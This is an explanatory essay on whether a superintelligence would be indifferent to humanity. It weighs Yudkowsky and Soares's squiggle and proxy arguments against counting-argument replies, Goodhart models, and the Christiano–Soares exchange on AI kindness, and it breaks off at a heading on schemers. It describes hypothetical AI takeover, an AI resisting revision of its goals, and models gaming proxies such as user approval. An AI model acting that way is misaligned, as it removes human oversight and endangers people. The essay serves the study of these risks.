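# Would a superintelligence be indifferent to humanity because other things satisfy its drives better? The argument, and the reply from how values are distributed

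## The two arguments and what each assumes

Researchers disagree about whether a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds humans at nearly every intellectual task, would leave room for people. One argument that it would not, called the other-stimuli argument, is that training leaves an AI with drives that need not be about people. A drive is a lasting tendency to bring about some kind of thing, whether or not the AI's makers intended it. A stimulus is any object, state or input that can satisfy a drive more or less well. Paperclips, spirals, tiny squiggles or titanium cubes might satisfy the AI's drives better than flourishing humans do. (These examples stand in for an object that nobody can name in advance.) On this argument, a superintelligence would then use the world's matter and energy for such things, and humanity would die out as a side effect.

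The reply, the distribution argument, is that the first argument treats an advanced AI's values as a random draw from all possible values. Capable agents come from particular processes, which would produce some values far more often than others, so the rarity of human-friendly values among all possible values would prove little about which values an advanced AI would have.

### From smiling faces to squiggles

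In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a way to make machines friendly. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into more capable machines, so that human happiness reinforced their behaviour. Yudkowsky (2008), a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied in a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He argued that a neural network trained to tell smiling faces from frowning ones might well put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class as a human smile. An AI wired to that network would look fine during development, when pleasing people was its only way to get smiles. Once it had its own nanotechnology, it could tile the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. Yudkowsky describes these as "stimuli classified into the same attractor" (quoted in Loosemore,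 *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*).

Hibbard objected that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than people do, so molecular smiley faces would never fool it. Yudkowsky replied in *Magical Categories* with a toy data set. The training examples are three smiles, labelled positive, and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car, labelled negative. The system later encounters a new smile, more frowns and cats, two galaxies, two nanofactories and two molecular smiley faces. One rule classes the molecular faces as smiles and another does not, yet both fit every label in the training data. The number of such rules is enormous. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to divide them into smiles and non-smiles. Which of the rules that fit the labels the system learns depends on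 inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to find some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

Yudkowsky added that a perfect smile detector would not help either. A powerful system that valued exactly what people call smiles would fix human faces into permanent smiles and start copying them. The example therefore contains two failures. The network can misjudge what counts as a smile, and even if it judges correctly, smiles were never what people cared about. In 2004 Hibbard amended his plan so that human expressions of agreement would correct the machine's definition of happiness. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would then mass-produce things that, by its own concepts, resembled programmers saying yes.

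The paperclip story makes the same point, though readers have often taken it to make a different one. *What's wrong with the paperclips scenario?* traces the story to 2003 and names two possible originators, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who used it in a mailing-list message that March. Many people came to picture a factory owner who orders an AI to make paperclips and gets more than he wanted. In October 2022 Yudkowsky complained publicly about this reading. According to the Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, he meant a goal that arises inside the system. The builders aim at something sensible, but training settles on something else that looks arbitrary to them. The name was changed for this reason. A squiggle is a tiny structure, worthless to humans, that stands for whatever an AI's drives turn out to favour most. Its small size is a guess,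 since small objects allow a higher count if each object counts once. The argument would work as well with giant mechanical clocks, provided that even a very broad-minded judge would see no value in them.

The best-known recent version is the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes their "easy call" that humanity loses control of superhuman AI by default. The essay *IABIED Book Review* quotes their claim that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". Their argument does not depend on anyone giving the AI foolish or wicked instructions.

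### One trained behaviour, many possible drives

Developers train a modern AI rather than writing its goals into it line by line. They use gradient descent, which changes the numbers inside a neural network little by little in whatever direction improves a score. In reinforcement learning, the system acts, a reward function scores what it did, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. In training on human feedback, people rate or compare the system's outputs, and their judgements either serve as the reward or teach a second model to predict what people would approve. *AI Safety 101*, a textbook overview, places this method with reward modelling under "learning by feedback". Human feedback can also shape training indirectly. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* criticises a design in which users' reported satisfaction adjusts a reward function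 that otherwise runs on signals from the environment, so that a little human data steers a lot of autonomous learning.

Hibbard's *Reply to AIRisk* describes reinforcement learning as a framework that separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them. In this framework, the reward is the motive. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree when it comes to systems produced by gradient descent. They argue that the reward shapes such a system's drives but need not become one of them.

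In *Why would an AI steer toward anything other ...*, a page of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI trained to paint a barn red. The AI may have come to prefer moving its arm in smooth, regular patterns, or getting approving looks from the owner, or bright colours. Most likely it has many preferences. Any of these preferences would produce a red barn, so the red barn doesn't show which ones the AI has. The difference would appear only in other circumstances, when the AI is smarter, has more control over its own inputs, or lives in a world it has changed. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the friendly manner of today's chatbots as a balance point among many internal forces, and they expect a new balance once conditions change.

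The smooth arm movements and approving looks in this story are proxies, things that went along with the intended target during training and that the system may value in its place. Yudkowsky and Soares give an example from current systems in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*. "Do what genuinely helps the user" and "do what makes the user say it helped" fit the training data equally well, and they hold that current models are learning to get the thumbs-up. They rely on a comparison with evolution, which gave squirrels an urge to hoard nuts rather than a plan for the winter.

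### The premises of the other-stimuli argument

In its strongest short form the argument has five premises.

1. Training leaves an AI with lasting drives that are not about human welfare.
2. Greater ability opens up a great many options that the system never had in training.
3. Of all the options then open, those that satisfy its drives best do not include flourishing humans.
4. The system pursues the best options it can find, and it has the power to get them.
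5. Nothing else in the system gives human welfare weight as an end.

It follows that such a system would put the world's resources into other stimuli and that people would lose what they need to live.

The barn supports the claim about stray drives. The claim about new options explains why good behaviour today does not settle the matter, since pleasing people may be the easiest way for a system with only weak means to get anything at all. On what the best options contain, *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, also from the supplement, states generally that an AI could get more of anything it values other than people themselves, such as symmetry, by putting human atoms to another use.

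The word "best" matters in the premise about pursuit, because a system that stopped once its drives were tolerably satisfied might leave a good deal untouched, including people. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that a superintelligence would not stop there. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they write that people will flourish after an AI has reshaped the world only if flourishing people are part of the outcome it most prefers among those it can reach.

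The premise that nothing else in the system gives weight to people is independent of the premise about stray drives. An AI could have a thousand drives that concern squiggles and one that concerns human welfare, and that one small drive might be enough if the AI were a superintelligence with the resources of a galaxy. Yudkowsky and Soares consider an AI that picks up millions or billions of preferences from its surroundings, including one for "free people getting what they want", and spends a tiny share of the universe on it. They doubt that this would go well. The preference would mix with the others, so the AI might preserve an edited humanity, much as a human conservationist with enough power might edit the parasites out of nature. The phrase also has many readings. An AI could grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity, hold people forever to the values of the 2020s,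 or count nearly all life forms as people and build a paradise for nematodes. Their claim is therefore that nothing in the system would give human welfare the *right kind* of weight, which is less stark and easier to believe than the claim that it would have no weight at all.

Loosemore challenges the same premise on design grounds. He argues that programmers could add checking code that halts any plan when it departs from what they now say they intended. He quotes a 2011 reply in which Yudkowsky says that an AI that wants its programmers to be satisfied with its code might do best by rewiring the programmers' brains. Loosemore thinks this reply tacitly assumes that efficiency outranks every other directive, and says a designer could rank it lower.

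Hibbard and Loosemore also share a broader complaint, that a machine clever enough to take over the galaxy would be clever enough to see that tiling it with smiley faces is absurd. The standard answer is the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom (2012) gave the thesis its usual form in *The Superintelligent Will*, which says that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He allows for exceptions, since a very simple system may lack the memory for complicated motives, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. In *Orthogonality*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if one mind could work out how to make vast numbers of tiny titanium cubes when paid enough, there is another possible mind that acts directly on the same calculations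 without being paid. That second mind would go on making cubes even if it understood ethics well enough to get full marks in a written exam.

Orthogonality is a claim about what is possible. Bostrom notes that it does not make an AI's goals unpredictable, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that it leaves open how easy or hard a given goal is to instil. The thesis answers the objection that a superintelligence would be too intelligent to want squiggles, but it does not establish any of the five premises.

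The conclusion is only that a superintelligence would be indifferent to humanity, not that it would be hostile. Indifference here means giving human welfare no weight as an end. The best-known line on the subject, repeated on the Alignment Forum page, begins "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you" and ends with the point that people are made of atoms the AI can use for something else. An indifferent system might even protect people for as long as they were useful to it.

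### The premises of the distribution argument

Someone could grant that an AI with squiggle-like drives is possible, and even that it would be lethal, and still ask how likely one is. *IABIED Book Review* reconstructs the confidence of Yudkowsky and Soares using a lottery analogy. A person who knows nothing about the winning number can still be almost sure of not holding it, because the chance of holding it is so small. The argument is that human-friendly values are likewise a tiny part of value-space, the set of all goals or preference orderings an agent could have, so an AI's values will almost surely fall elsewhere. This is a counting argument, an inference from "most possible goals are of kind X" to "the AI's goal will probably be of kind X", and the reply disputes that inference.

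1. To conclude that a superintelligence will *probably* be indifferent to humanity, one needs a measure over value-space, that is, a rule that says how much probability each region gets.
2. Nothing justifies spreading that probability evenly.
3. The processes that actually produce capable agents concentrate them in some regions.
4. Those regions hold values compatible with human flourishing.

If all four hold, a superintelligence would probably leave room for people.

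The premise about even spreading brings in a second sense of "indifference". The principle of indifference assigns equal probability to possibilities when nothing is known to favour any of them. It is a rule for estimating probabilities and has nothing to do with what an AI cares about. A defender of the distribution argument rejects this principle, at least for value-space, and therefore doubts that an AI would be indifferent to humanity.

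Bostrom partly grants that real processes concentrate agents. He describes human minds as a small, tight cluster in the space of possible minds, in which Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbours. He would not be surprised if intelligent aliens had motives to do with food, injury or offspring, because evolution tends to produce such motives. He also lists reasons why the goals of artificial minds might be predictable. Competent designers may manage to install the goal they chose, and a system copied from a human brain may inherit human motives. But he thinks it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, than one with human-like values. This is also a claim about the measure, and it counts against us.

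The distribution argument has a gap here, because the premise that the favoured regions are compatible with human flourishing does not follow from the other three. Capable agents might cluster tightly around values that leave no room for people. Yudkowsky and Soares take roughly this position. They accept in *Orthogonality* that any method of growing an AI makes some preferences easier to instil than others, but add that the ones gradient descent makes disproportionately easy are complex, weird and unintended. A character in their dialogue on the same page supposes that love and friendship might turn up in quite a few evolved species, but she is less hopeful about machines because the process that makes them is so different.

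Without its last premise, the distribution argument would still show that the rarity of human-friendly values is a poor reason to expect indifference. The probability of indifference would then have to be estimated from what is known about training, so the argument would not show that people are safe. It also doesn't refute the claim that squiggles would satisfy most drives better than people would. Someone can accept that claim entirely and still expect most capable AIs to have, among their drives, one that is about people.

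Supporters of the hopeful premise therefore need a separate reason to believe it, and the usual one is that developers train AI on human writing and then reward what people like. The philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog thinks the natural result is "a creature we like". He gives present-day methods of this sort about a 70 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophic misalignment on their own. After factoring in his other grounds for hope, he estimates the chance of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI at 2.6 per cent. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, which quotes him, disputes the premise, arguing that people's approval is itself a proxy and that an AI trained on feedback from slaveholders would have learned to argue for slavery. The essay adds that human feedback is already only a small part of training, which now consists mostly of predicting text, feedback from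 other AI models and tasks with checkable answers.

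## Theory: why the best object for a drive is rarely a flourishing human

Yudkowsky and Soares think it is a mistake to hope that an AI whose drives are not about people will keep humans because they happen to be, or to make, something it likes. They argue against one such case in detail in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

### Symmetry, simple explanations and truth

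Suppose that AI companies grow a smarter-than-human AI that cares about symmetry. The AI could rearrange the atoms of a human body into something far more symmetrical, even though the body's left half roughly mirrors its right. Humans also make huge numbers of car wheels, but the AI could turn the matter of human civilisation into factories that produce symmetrical objects faster. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the hope that such an AI would keep humans around with the plot of *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in pods to generate heat and electricity, although other generators would work better.

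They then suppose that the AI has a peculiar notion of symmetry on which humans are outstanding specimens. The people alive today would still not be the most symmetrical humans possible, so the AI would get more of what it wanted by cloning the most symmetrical person it could find or by engineering improved ones. It would also have no reason to let them wander about. It could keep more humans with the same space and resources if it stored them compactly, so they would probably end up in something like a farm.

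Their real-world comparison is egg production. Hens are the cheapest source of eggs, and farm executives who care mainly about the egg count have put them in miserable conditions. Farmers replaced the hens of a thousand years ago with faster layers, and they bred meat chickens with breasts so large that some cannot walk. Companies may stop keeping cows at all if they learn to make beef without them. Pressure to treat hens better comes from people who care at least a little about the hens themselves, not from the wish for eggs. So even a drive that did need humans might preserve them but make their lives dreadful.

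The machine-learning researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who helped invent recurrent neural networks, had a more sophisticated hope. According to *Taking the AI's Perspective*, another page of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, he wanted to give superintelligent AIs the single overriding goal of finding simple explanations for everything they observe. Simple explanations are more often correct, and people often find simple things beautiful. (A symmetrical face is simple in this sense because you can describe nearly all of it by describing one half.) An AI with this goal would have some taste for science and art, and Schmidhuber expected it to value the creatures that produce both.

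At a conference in 2009, Yudkowsky argued against him that the AI could build an enormous number of devices that each generate complicated-looking data from a short number, called a seed. When a device then revealed its seed, the AI would have a very simple explanation for something complicated, and it could get these explanations thousands or millions of times faster than by talking to living humans. Most people would find this hollow, but an AI that wanted only simple explanations would have no reason to mind.

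Yudkowsky and Soares see the same error in the plan of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. By their account, xAI hopes to make its AI care above all about truth and curiosity, on the grounds that humans generate truths and inspire curiosity. They reply that human life would not maximize any concrete measure of truth-seeking. A machine can produce random true arithmetic equations without end, for example. Even an AI that preferred the sort of truths people tend to express could get more of them without keeping people, and other producers of such "truths" would take fewer resources to feed than today's population.

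These replies need only one option that beats free and happy humans by the AI's own standard. They don't have to predict what a superintelligence would do, because it could find that option too, or a better one. But each example concerns a drive towards one thing that can be accumulated without limit, and a trained system's drives may be messier. A more general argument has to start from how strongly satisfying a drive correlates with human welfare across all the options open to an AI.

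### What selection does to welfare

In a simple model, each option has a drive score, which measures how well it satisfies the AI's drives, and a welfare score, which measures how much human welfare it contains. Both scores are in standard deviations from the average option. Each follows a bell curve, and together they are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5. The AI looks through a million options and takes the one with the highest drive score, which on average is about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean. For jointly normal scores, expected welfare is the correlation times the drive score, so the chosen option's expected welfare is about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean.

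Selection alone therefore does no harm here. Welfare still varies around its expected value, with a standard deviation of 0.87, but the chosen option has only about a 1 in 400 chance of being worse for people than the average one. Searching more options raises expected welfare further. Among a trillion options, the best drive score is about 7.1 standard deviations above the mean, and the expected welfare of that option is about 3.6 above. The AI still misses the option that is best for people, but an imperfect match between drives and welfare is not enough to support the other-stimuli argument.

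The result changes if the error, the part of the drive score that has nothing to do with welfare, is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under the bell curve, as with financial returns. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the score as U = V + X, where V is true value and X is error, and consider the options whose score exceeds some threshold. If X is independent of V and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected value of V among those options falls back towards its average across all options as the threshold rises. If X has a light enough tail and V has no upper limit, the expected value of V grows without limit.

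This is because a very large sum of heavy-tailed quantities nearly always gets most of its size from a single term. An option's extremely high drive score therefore comes from the error term, so it is almost no evidence about welfare.

Suppose the correlation between drive and welfare stays at 0.5, but the error follows a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed curve. The best of a million options then typically scores nearly 60 standard deviations above average on the drive, but its expected welfare is only about 0.03 standard deviations above average. The same correlation is now almost useless for predicting welfare among the highest-scoring options.

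In this result, welfare drops to the average and no lower. How bad that is depends on what the average option contains. For a chatbot whose developers are adjusting its answers, the average is an ordinary answer from the model they started with, which is harmless enough. For a superintelligence choosing among all the ways to arrange the matter of a solar system, the average arrangement contains nobody. Even an arrangement 2.4 standard deviations above that average might contain nobody. Much of the conclusion therefore depends on the assumption that people are rare among the superintelligence's options before any selection takes place.

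Light tails don't guarantee safety either, because the error may depend on welfare. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is normally distributed and the error is zero except for options of middling value, where it varies widely. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of V, but the highest scores still go to middling options with large positive errors, so the expected value of V again falls back to the average.

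To see which case resembles actual training, Kwa and colleagues examined two openly available reward models, the networks that stand in for human judgement when developers train on feedback. They scored 30,000 random strings of text with each model, and used the larger model to score another 16,000 strings written by a chatbot. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although the larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. They also searched automatically for strings with unusually high scores and found only modest scores. But there are more than 10^2000 possible strings, so they could easily have missed an extreme one. Other researchers had found that quality eventually declines when developers optimise hard against a reward model, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between error and value explains this. The reward models they tested were small and medium-sized, and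 a reward model's scores are not the drives of the system trained on them.

Developers usually penalise a model in training for drifting from its starting point, an earlier model that learned from human writing and so behaves in a fairly human way. Kwa and colleagues' main theorem shows that this safeguard can fail when reward is heavy-tailed. A model can then earn an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting point, because it needs to produce its extreme outputs only very rarely. They think training would more likely produce a different result. Still, a system's close statistical resemblance to a human-like model does not guarantee that it will act like that model in the rare cases that matter most to its score.

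### Competition for the same resources

Both calculations leave out scarcity. If everything has to be made from the same limited matter and energy, more of one thing eventually means less of another. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modelled a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose goal includes only some of them. All the attributes compete for limited resources. They proved that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute left out of the goal ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could score higher by giving up a little of it and using the freed resources to raise an attribute in its goal, so the state would not be final.

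Their worked example is a website that recommends content. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four quantities cannot add up to more than 100. An even split gives 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the designer tells the system to pursue only revenue and engagement quality, and no attribute can fall below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. The total rises at first, because the system starts with little revenue and plenty of diversity, but then levels off and falls below where it began. The same thing happens whichever two attributes the designer chooses.

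A fall from 20 to 14.1 is not a catastrophe. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need two conditions for the loss to exceed any given amount. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Second, some omitted attribute must be able to drop low enough for the damage to outweigh every gain. Human survival seems to meet the second condition, because people need food, water and a narrow range of temperatures, all of which depend on matter and energy that an AI could use for something else.

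This model best fits the symmetry example. Among ordinary options, satisfying the AI's drives may even correlate with people's welfare, since a world with more resources can support both more symmetrical objects and more happy people. Once the AI uses all the resources there are, more of one means less of the other. Extremal Goodhart occurs when a correlation that held among ordinary options breaks down under strong optimisation, and scarcity is a particularly simple way for this to happen.

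Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to prevent the loss. The first is for the robot to hold every omitted attribute at its present level, so that all its gains are real gains for the person. This is hard to arrange because nobody has a full list of the attributes. The second is for people to keep revising the goal to cover whatever currently matters most to them. This works only if the robot doesn't waste resources, doesn't change the world faster than people can respond, and lets them go on revising. A superintelligence that had already taken control would be unlikely to let people revise its goal.

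### Drives that are almost human

The drives discussed so far leave people out, but in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argued that even nearly human drives, with a few mistakes, may produce nothing of value. A mind with almost all human values but no boredom might find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. A mind that cared about enjoyable feelings but not about what they refer to would feel as if it were making discoveries and helping friends while doing neither. A mind that placed no value on conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky is unsure that this is possible. He concludes that "a single blow" in the right place can destroy all value, but allows that many other blows would not.

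Yudkowsky anticipated the objection to the boredom example that any intelligent agent needs novelty to learn. He argues that an efficient agent explores only until further exploration stops helping, and then repeats the best thing it has found. He considers the human wish for a steady supply of new things for their own sake a peculiarity of how humans evolved.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replied that Yudkowsky's examples all remove one component of human values entirely. A person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face might forget the nose. A system that learns from a lot of data tends to make smaller errors of a different kind, and the faces that networks generate nearly all have noses. She cannot think of a slight difference in values, such as a little more weight on satisfaction relative to joy, that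 would be a disaster when spread across the cosmos. Humans also differ from one another, so "human values" cover a range, and an AI's values could fall within it. Her argument applies only to an AI that has learned values close to ours, and she accepts that a system that only pretended to share them during training could have almost any values.

In his essay *An Even Deeper Atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith looked for a general argument for the fragility claim. The best one he found is extremal Goodhart. A slightly wrong goal may correlate with the right one among familiar options, but an AI that optimises hard searches a far larger space. If the correlation fails there, the option that scores best on the wrong goal is no better by the right goal than a random arrangement of matter, which is worth nothing to us. Carlsmith doesn't think the argument is conclusive, because it doesn't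 explain when or why the correlation fails. The calculations above show that this depends on the conditions. The correlation never fails between jointly normal quantities, however hard the search, but it does fail when error is heavy-tailed or resources are scarce.

Carlsmith also points out that the argument proves too much, because it applies to humans as well as machines. Some of his friends would be content with endless repetition of a perfect experience, or with life inside an experience machine, and by Yudkowsky's examples their values would ruin the future. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible, agree about nearly every everyday question. But if each had a universe to optimise, the classical utilitarian would fill it with bliss and the negative utilitarian would empty it. Carlsmith borrows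 the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison of moral systems to railway lines that share a track through the city and then split towards opposite ends of the region.

Anyone who trusts other humans with the future must therefore think that something limits extremal Goodhart between humans, and the same thing might limit it between humans and some AIs. Carlsmith thinks many humans would create a far better future than one full of paperclips. The evidence for this is thin, because no human has ever had the power to rearrange a galaxy. Still, the human case suggests that a small difference in values doesn't by itself show that the outcome would be worthless.

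Rarity doesn't settle the matter either, because a narrow target is a problem mainly when nothing steers towards it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* grants that only a narrow range of futures would be close to the best possible, but adds that very few ways of shaping metal make a flying machine, and aeroplanes are still common because people aimed to build them.

### Would a little care be enough?

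Suppose an AI divides its resources between squiggles and humans, giving weight e to humans and 1 − e to squiggles. Whether a small e helps humans depends on how quickly the AI's interest in each thing fades as the AI gets more of that thing.

If utility is linear, the billionth squiggle is worth as much as the first. So if the AI gets more value from using one more unit of resources on squiggles than on humans, that stays true however many squiggles it has made. When squiggles and humans need equal resources, humans get nothing whenever e, the weight the AI gives them, is below one half, so an AI that cared 49 per cent about humans would still use everything for squiggles.

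With logarithmic utility, each doubling is worth the same as the one before, so a first star for humans is worth much more than one extra star's worth of squiggles. The AI maximises (1 − e) ln s + e ln h, where s and h are the shares that go to squiggles and humans and add up to one. At the optimum e/h equals (1 − e)/s, so humans get exactly the share e. This holds however few resources each squiggle takes, because making squiggles more efficiently adds only a constant to the AI's utility. The table gives the result for e = 10^-10 in a galaxy of 10^11 stars, and includes square-root utility as an intermediate case.

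| How utility grows with resources | Share for humans | Out of 10^11 stars |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | none |
| Square root | about 10^-20 | a billionth of one star |
| Logarithmic | 10^-10 | ten stars |

A billionth of the Sun's output is about twice the sunlight that falls on the Earth, so the logarithm isn't essential. Humans need only that the AI's interest in squiggles fades at a reasonable rate as it gets more of them. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence's interest would fade this way, and it wouldn't if the drive were for the largest possible number of squiggles, which is linear by definition.

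Paul Christiano, who helped develop training on human feedback, made this point to Soares in a 2023 public exchange about "cosmopolitan values", the hope that an alien future could still be a good one. Christiano puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent, but he objected to the claim that an AI would care so little about people that it would use them for their atoms. He defines "kindness" as giving some resources to weak agents that happen to exist, so that they can get what they want. He thinks humans would spend well over a millionth of their resources this way, while Soares and Yudkowsky seemed to him about 90 per cent sure that an AI would spend less than a trillionth. Humans are the only smart minds anyone has observed, and he found it strange to be so confident that the next kind would be a million times less kind. He added that the messier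 a mind's preferences are, the more chances there are for one of them to be kind.

Soares granted that an AI which spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying existing people's preferences, in precisely the right way, might well give them an enjoyable future. He doubted that an AI would do it in the right way. Asked whether he would pay five dollars to satisfy the preferences of all fish, he said he might, but not if the same money could help the fish grow into creatures that understood friendship. He suspected that humans who met a young alien species would do something similar. An AI could likewise care about things very like humans without caring about what people want. Even if its values give people a tiny weight, that does not protect them if something similar to people satisfies that part of its values better, because the AI will spend the resources on that instead.

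The problem in the symmetry example therefore also applies to the caring drive. Even if humans are the kind of thing an AI likes, the humans who exist may not be the best examples of it.

Christiano replied that ordinary kindness doesn't work that way. If people try to help some creatures and the creatures hate the help, people normally try something else. Respect for what others want usually includes respect for their independence, and nobody needs a perfect theory of others' deepest wishes to avoid killing them. Soares came to give some weight to the possibility that a misaligned AI would keep existing people and "warp them in some direction it prefers" instead of killing them, though he was unsure how much. Another participant asked why an AI that is one-trillionth kind would not also be one-trillionth cruel, since humans are both. The same arithmetic applies to cruelty, so a small weight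 could keep people alive in conditions that make them wish they had died.

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, illustrates how an AI's care could end up directed at something other than humans. In one of its two endings, an AI kills humanity and later fills office-like buildings with bioengineered creatures that are to humans what corgis are to wolves. All day the creatures look at readouts of what is going on and excitedly approve of everything, which satisfies some of the AI's drives. A reader objected that if the AI wanted something like humans, it would be easier to disempower the existing ones than to kill them and breed imitations. One of the scenario's authors replied that the team was very uncertain, and thought it quite plausible that such an AI would keep nearly everyone alive in a strange and powerless condition.

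### Satiation, cost and the people who already exist

The step from "its drives are not about us" to "it has no use for us" requires drives that do not satiate. Grace notes that an AI whose goals are easy to satisfy, or concern only the near future, need not try to control everything. But the AI has to be satisfied with its *efforts* as well as with the result. Grace can imagine a thermostat that becomes so good at seizing opportunities to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit that it buys research and builds a mining empire. She thinks many useful systems might instead push towards a goal in the situations they were built for, without looking for strange new ways to reach it or making themselves more single-minded. Such a system could have a drive that squiggles would satisfy best and never look for squiggles.

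Taking people's resources must also gain the AI more than it loses. For a superintelligence with a galaxy to use, the gain is small. The Earth catches less than half a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI with almost any concern for people could leave it to them. If the AI has linear utility and no such concern, a very small gain is enough. The *AI 2027* author who answered the reader gives the example of an AI that cares only about the total amount of good in the universe. It might accept the death of all humans if that made its industrial growth 0.01 per cent faster, because it would then reach more galaxies before they drifted out of range. The AI's first factories would also be on Earth, so the Earth's resources would be worth most to it at the very start.

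The last requirement is that the AI give no weight to the people who already exist. Caring about humans as a kind of thing may not help those people, as the clones and the corgi-like creatures show. Humans themselves might not give existing people special weight after enough reflection. One participant in the exchange with Soares expected that he would eventually stop favouring minds that merely happened to be alive in 2022 over better ones that could exist instead. Christiano disagreed, because he does not believe that people with plenty of time to think would give up 99 per cent of their kindness towards those already here.

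## Probability: can one say that most possible values are bad for humans?

People might survive an AI with mostly squiggle-like drives if one of its other drives gave the right kind of weight to people who already exist. The lottery analogy suggests that such a drive is very unlikely, because human-friendly values make up a tiny part of value-space. This reasoning works for a real lottery because the organisers give every ticket the same chance. No one selects an AI's values that way, so the step from "rare among possible values" to "unlikely" needs other support. The obvious candidate is the principle of indifference, which would give every possibility the same probability.

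### Three answers to one question

The principle seems right for coins and dice. The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that these examples mislead, because people make coins and dice so that their outcomes are equally likely. Even for a die, the principle gives the wrong result if you apply it to orientations instead of faces. A falling die can point in any direction, and if every orientation were equally likely when it stopped, dice would often come to rest on a corner.

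The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the best-known problem of this kind in 1889. An equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle. Someone randomly draws a chord, which is a straight line between two points on the circle. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle?

1. Choose the two ends of the chord at random, and turn the triangle so that one end is at a corner. The corners divide the circle into three equal arcs. The chord is longer than a side only if its other end falls on the arc opposite, so the probability is 1/3.
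2. Choose a radius, choose a point at random along it, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. Each side of the triangle is half a radius from the centre. The chord is longer than a side if it passes closer than that, so the probability is 1/2.
3. Choose a point at random inside the circle and make it the chord's midpoint. The chord is longer than a side if the midpoint falls inside a smaller circle with half the radius. That circle has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

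All of these calculations are valid, but each spreads probability evenly over a different quantity, and an even spread over one is uneven over the others. The question has a single answer only once we specify how the chord is chosen. For example, if someone spins a pointer twice and joins the two points where it stops, the answer is 1/3.

The principle of indifference gives different probabilities for an AI's goals depending on how the possibilities are listed. If they are "cares about humans" and "doesn't care about humans", the probability of human-friendly values is 1/2. If the AI cares about exactly one of a thousand things, including humans, the probability is 1/1000. If it cares about 50 of the thousand, and every set of 50 is equally likely, the probability that humans are included is 5 per cent. If every combination of any size is equally likely, it is 1/2 again, because half the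 combinations include humans. The choice of items is also arbitrary, since the list's author could split "humans" into human happiness, human freedom and human approval, or split "squiggles" into a million shapes.

Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, argues that principles of this kind tend to produce incoherent views in paradoxical cases, and that people who adopt one usually confuse uncertainty, where nobody knows the odds, with risk, where the odds are known.

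The philosopher Michael Huemer keeps a restricted version of the principle. If one quantity explains another, he would spread probability evenly only over the first. For a chord made with a pointer, that means the two ends. If an AI had a separate "goal slot", and the rest of the system worked towards whatever was in it, the AI's goals would explain its behaviour and one might spread probability over goals. Belrose and Pope doubt that training produces such systems, because a network trained as a whole for its task generally does better than one assembled from reusable parts. They think "goal" is a label people put on patterns of behaviour, so goals are the wrong thing to spread probability over. Their argument does not need so strong a claim. A person who books a flight because she wants to be in New York has a goal that helps explain what she does, and a capable AI might have goals in the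 same sense without having a slot.

Developers do choose a neural network's starting numbers at random. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, discusses work by Chris Mingard and collaborators suggesting that training sometimes acts like drawing repeatedly from this starting distribution until a draw performs well enough. If training always worked this way, there would be a correct measure over value-space. It would not be spread evenly over values, because many settings of a network's numbers can produce the same behaviour. Nobody knows how to calculate how much of that measure belongs to human-friendly values.

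### Counting schemers and counting networks

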